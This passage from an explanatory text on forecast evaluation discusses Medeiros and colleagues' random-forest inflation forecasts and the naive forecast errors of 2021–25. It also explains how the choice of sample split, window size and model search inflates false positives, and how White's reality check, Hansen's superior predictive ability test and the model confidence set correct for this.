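| Twelve months ahead | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Total over the next twelve months | 0.77 | 1.22 | 0.91 |

Their introduction describes the average gain as about 30 per cent of the MSE, but their tables give RMSE ratios. The random forest's ratio averaged 0.74 over all horizons, a 26 per cent cut in RMSE and a 46 per cent cut in MSE. The MAE fell by 27 per cent, about as much as the RMSE, which also suggests that the tables are labelled correctly.

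Much of the random forest's gain over the random walk for single months reflects a weak benchmark. Monthly inflation in this sample has a correlation of 0.42 with the previous month's, but the correlations at lags of 2 to 36 months average only about 0.01. At those lags, forecasting the sample's average inflation rate every month would give a relative RMSE of about 0.71 against a random walk, close to the random forest's, though nobody could have known that average in 1990, after two decades of higher inflation. Against the autoregression, the random forest's RMSE was 6 to 11 per cent lower. The result for the next twelve months is more impressive, because the random walk there repeats the past year's total inflation, as Atkeson and Ohanian's naive average does.

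Medeiros and colleagues also checked whether a few episodes explained the gain by computing RMSEs over every 48-month window. The random forest beat all three benchmarks in 68 to 100 per cent of windows, depending on the horizon. Its average ratio was 0.79 in 1990–2000 and 0.73 in 2001–15, when inflation was much more volatile. The random forest's lead over its rivals was larger in recessions, but not statistically significant, since only 34 of the 312 months fell in recessions.

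The evidence for 2021–25 is thinner. *Misled by the Phillips Curve* (Mui, 2023), a report for the advocacy group Employ America, examined two Phillips-curve models that failed to predict the fall in inflation after 2022, while unemployment stayed low. Despite this serious failure, such a model could still have a good ratio, because the naive average also failed. The table uses official consumer price inflation for the years to June.

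| Year to June | Inflation | Naive forecast (last year's rate) | Naive forecast's error | Error of a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 2023 | 3.0 | 9.1 | −6.1 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

In June 2022, a model that predicted 6 per cent inflation for the next year would have been 3 percentage points too high, but its error would have been half the naive forecast's. A constant forecast of 2 per cent, which missed the whole surge, has a relative RMSE of 0.93 over the five years. Excluding the year to June 2023 raises the ratio to 1.31.

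The naive forecast's RMSE over these five years is 3.8 points, compared with about 0.6 for the smoother GDP price index in 1984–2004. Its squared errors over the five years total about ten times those for the earlier 21 years. Any long evaluation that includes 2021–23 will therefore mostly measure how forecasters did in those three years, unless the evaluator also reports the periods separately.

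### Choosing where the evaluation starts

Evaluators have to decide how much data to use for the first estimates and when to start scoring the forecasts. In the twelve-year example, starting in year 8 gives a relative RMSE of 0.71 and starting in year 9 gives 1.00. If an analyst tries several starting points and reports the best, the usual significance tests are no longer valid.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often this search produces a false positive for a regression that adds one useless predictor to its benchmark. A researcher who starts the evaluation period at every point between 10 and 90 per cent of the sample, and reports the lowest p-value, finds a result significant at the 5 per cent level 15 per cent of the time, about as often as someone who tries three independent tests. The inflation is limited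 because evaluations with nearby starting points use mostly the same forecasts.

False successes are most common when the evaluation starts late and therefore covers few forecasts. Trying only the starting points between 80 and 90 per cent of the way through the sample produces a false success more than 10 per cent of the time. Starting early also gives the test more power to detect a real gain. Hansen and Timmermann propose computing the p-value at every starting point and requiring the smallest to be below a stricter threshold, which is 1.3 per cent for a 5 per cent test with one extra predictor.

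They applied this to monthly US stock returns for 1926–2010, with evaluations starting between 1934 and 2002. A regression on the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds, appeared to forecast better than the average return if the evaluation started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which isn't significant even at the 10 per cent level after the adjustment. For the dividend yield the smallest p-value was below 0.001, which remained significant. For US inflation, adding four summary measures of 131 economic series to an autoregression seemed to help if the evaluation started after 1979, but the gain was also insignificant after the adjustment.

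The problem exists even if each researcher tries only one starting point, because researchers read each other's work and a starting point that has produced good results is likely to become popular.

Richter and Smetanina give an example of how much the results can depend on when the evaluation starts. They forecast the daily variance of IBM's share price returns with two versions of a standard volatility model that differ only in the assumed distribution of the shocks. They used data for 2006–17 and started the evaluation at various dates from December 2010. The Diebold–Mariano test showed no significant difference for many starting dates, but it significantly favoured one version for some dates and the other version for others.

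The length of the estimation window raises the same problem. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list windows used in exchange-rate studies, including 93, 120 and 216 months and 42, 45, 59 and 104 quarters. Trying many windows makes false positives more likely, but relying on one arbitrary window can miss real predictability, for example if a relationship lasted only ten years and the window covers twenty. Rossi and Inoue recommend computing the test for every window between 15 and 85 per cent of the sample and using either the largest statistic or the average, with critical values that allow for the search.

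Rossi and Inoue applied their test to exchange rates and found stronger evidence for economic models than earlier studies had, in several cases because short windows worked better. Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, had argued that studies overstated their positive results partly because they didn't check other time periods. Both findings can be right, because the test can show that a model beats the random walk with some window, but a forecaster needs to know which window to use before seeing the results.

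### Searching over models

If a model is no better than its benchmark, a valid test at the 5 per cent level still finds a significant gain 5 per cent of the time. For $K$ independent models of this kind, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^K$$

The best relative RMSE from a search over many models can look impressive by chance. With ten forecasts and an error correlation of 0.9, Ashley's 5 per cent threshold was a relative RMSE of 0.77. If 20 independent models were only as accurate as the benchmark, the best of them would still reach that threshold in 64 per cent of cases.

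The Bonferroni correction is a simple method that divides the significance level by the number of models. At the 5 per cent level, each of 20 models then needs a p-value below 0.25 per cent. The correction is valid but often too strict, because models that use the same data tend to succeed and fail together, and 20 nearly identical models amount to about one test.

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, allows for this similarity. Let $\bar{d}_k$ be model $k$'s average loss differential over $n$ forecasts.

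1. Compute the best model's result, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar{d}_k$.
2. Draw periods at random with replacement, in blocks if the differentials are correlated over time. Use the same periods for every model, and compute the new averages $\bar{d}^*_k$.
3. Compute $V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar{d}^*_k - \bar{d}_k)$. Subtracting $\bar{d}_k$ makes every model exactly as accurate as the benchmark in the simulated data.
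4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ that are at least as large as $V$.

If no model is better than the benchmark, the reality check gives a false success no more than about 5 per cent of the time, however many models are in the set. But because it treats every model as equal to the benchmark, adding very bad models with erratic errors can raise the simulated maximums and hide a good model's real gain.

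Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each model's average differential by its standard error, so erratic models no longer dominate. It also stops treating clearly bad models as equal to the benchmark, meaning those whose average differential is more than $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$ standard errors below zero, or about 1.75 with 100 forecasts.

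The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, has no benchmark. It starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the analyst removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, a 95 per cent model confidence set contains the best model at least 95 per cent of the time. If the data are uninformative, most of the models remain in the set, so being in it isn't evidence of skill.

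| Procedure | What it tests | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% tests | Whether each model beats the benchmark | A false success for any one model |
| Reality check | Whether the best model beats the benchmark | A false success anywhere in the set |
| Superior predictive ability | The same, with less influence from bad models | A false success anywhere in the set |
| Model confidence set | Which models may be the best | Removing the best model |

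Medeiros and colleagues used both of Hansen's methods. In their version of the test of superior predictive ability, each model takes a turn as the benchmark, so a low p-value means some other model is better. The random walk's average p-value for squared errors was 0.01 and the random forest's was 0.93. The random forest and ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks the coefficients, were both in the model confidence set at every horizon. These were 50 per cent sets, which are smaller than 95 per cent sets but may leave out the best model up to half the time.

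All these corrections require a complete list of the models tried. If a developer tries 20 models, deletes 19 and applies the reality check to the one that remains, the check becomes an ordinary test of one model, and the chance of a false success is still 64 per cent.
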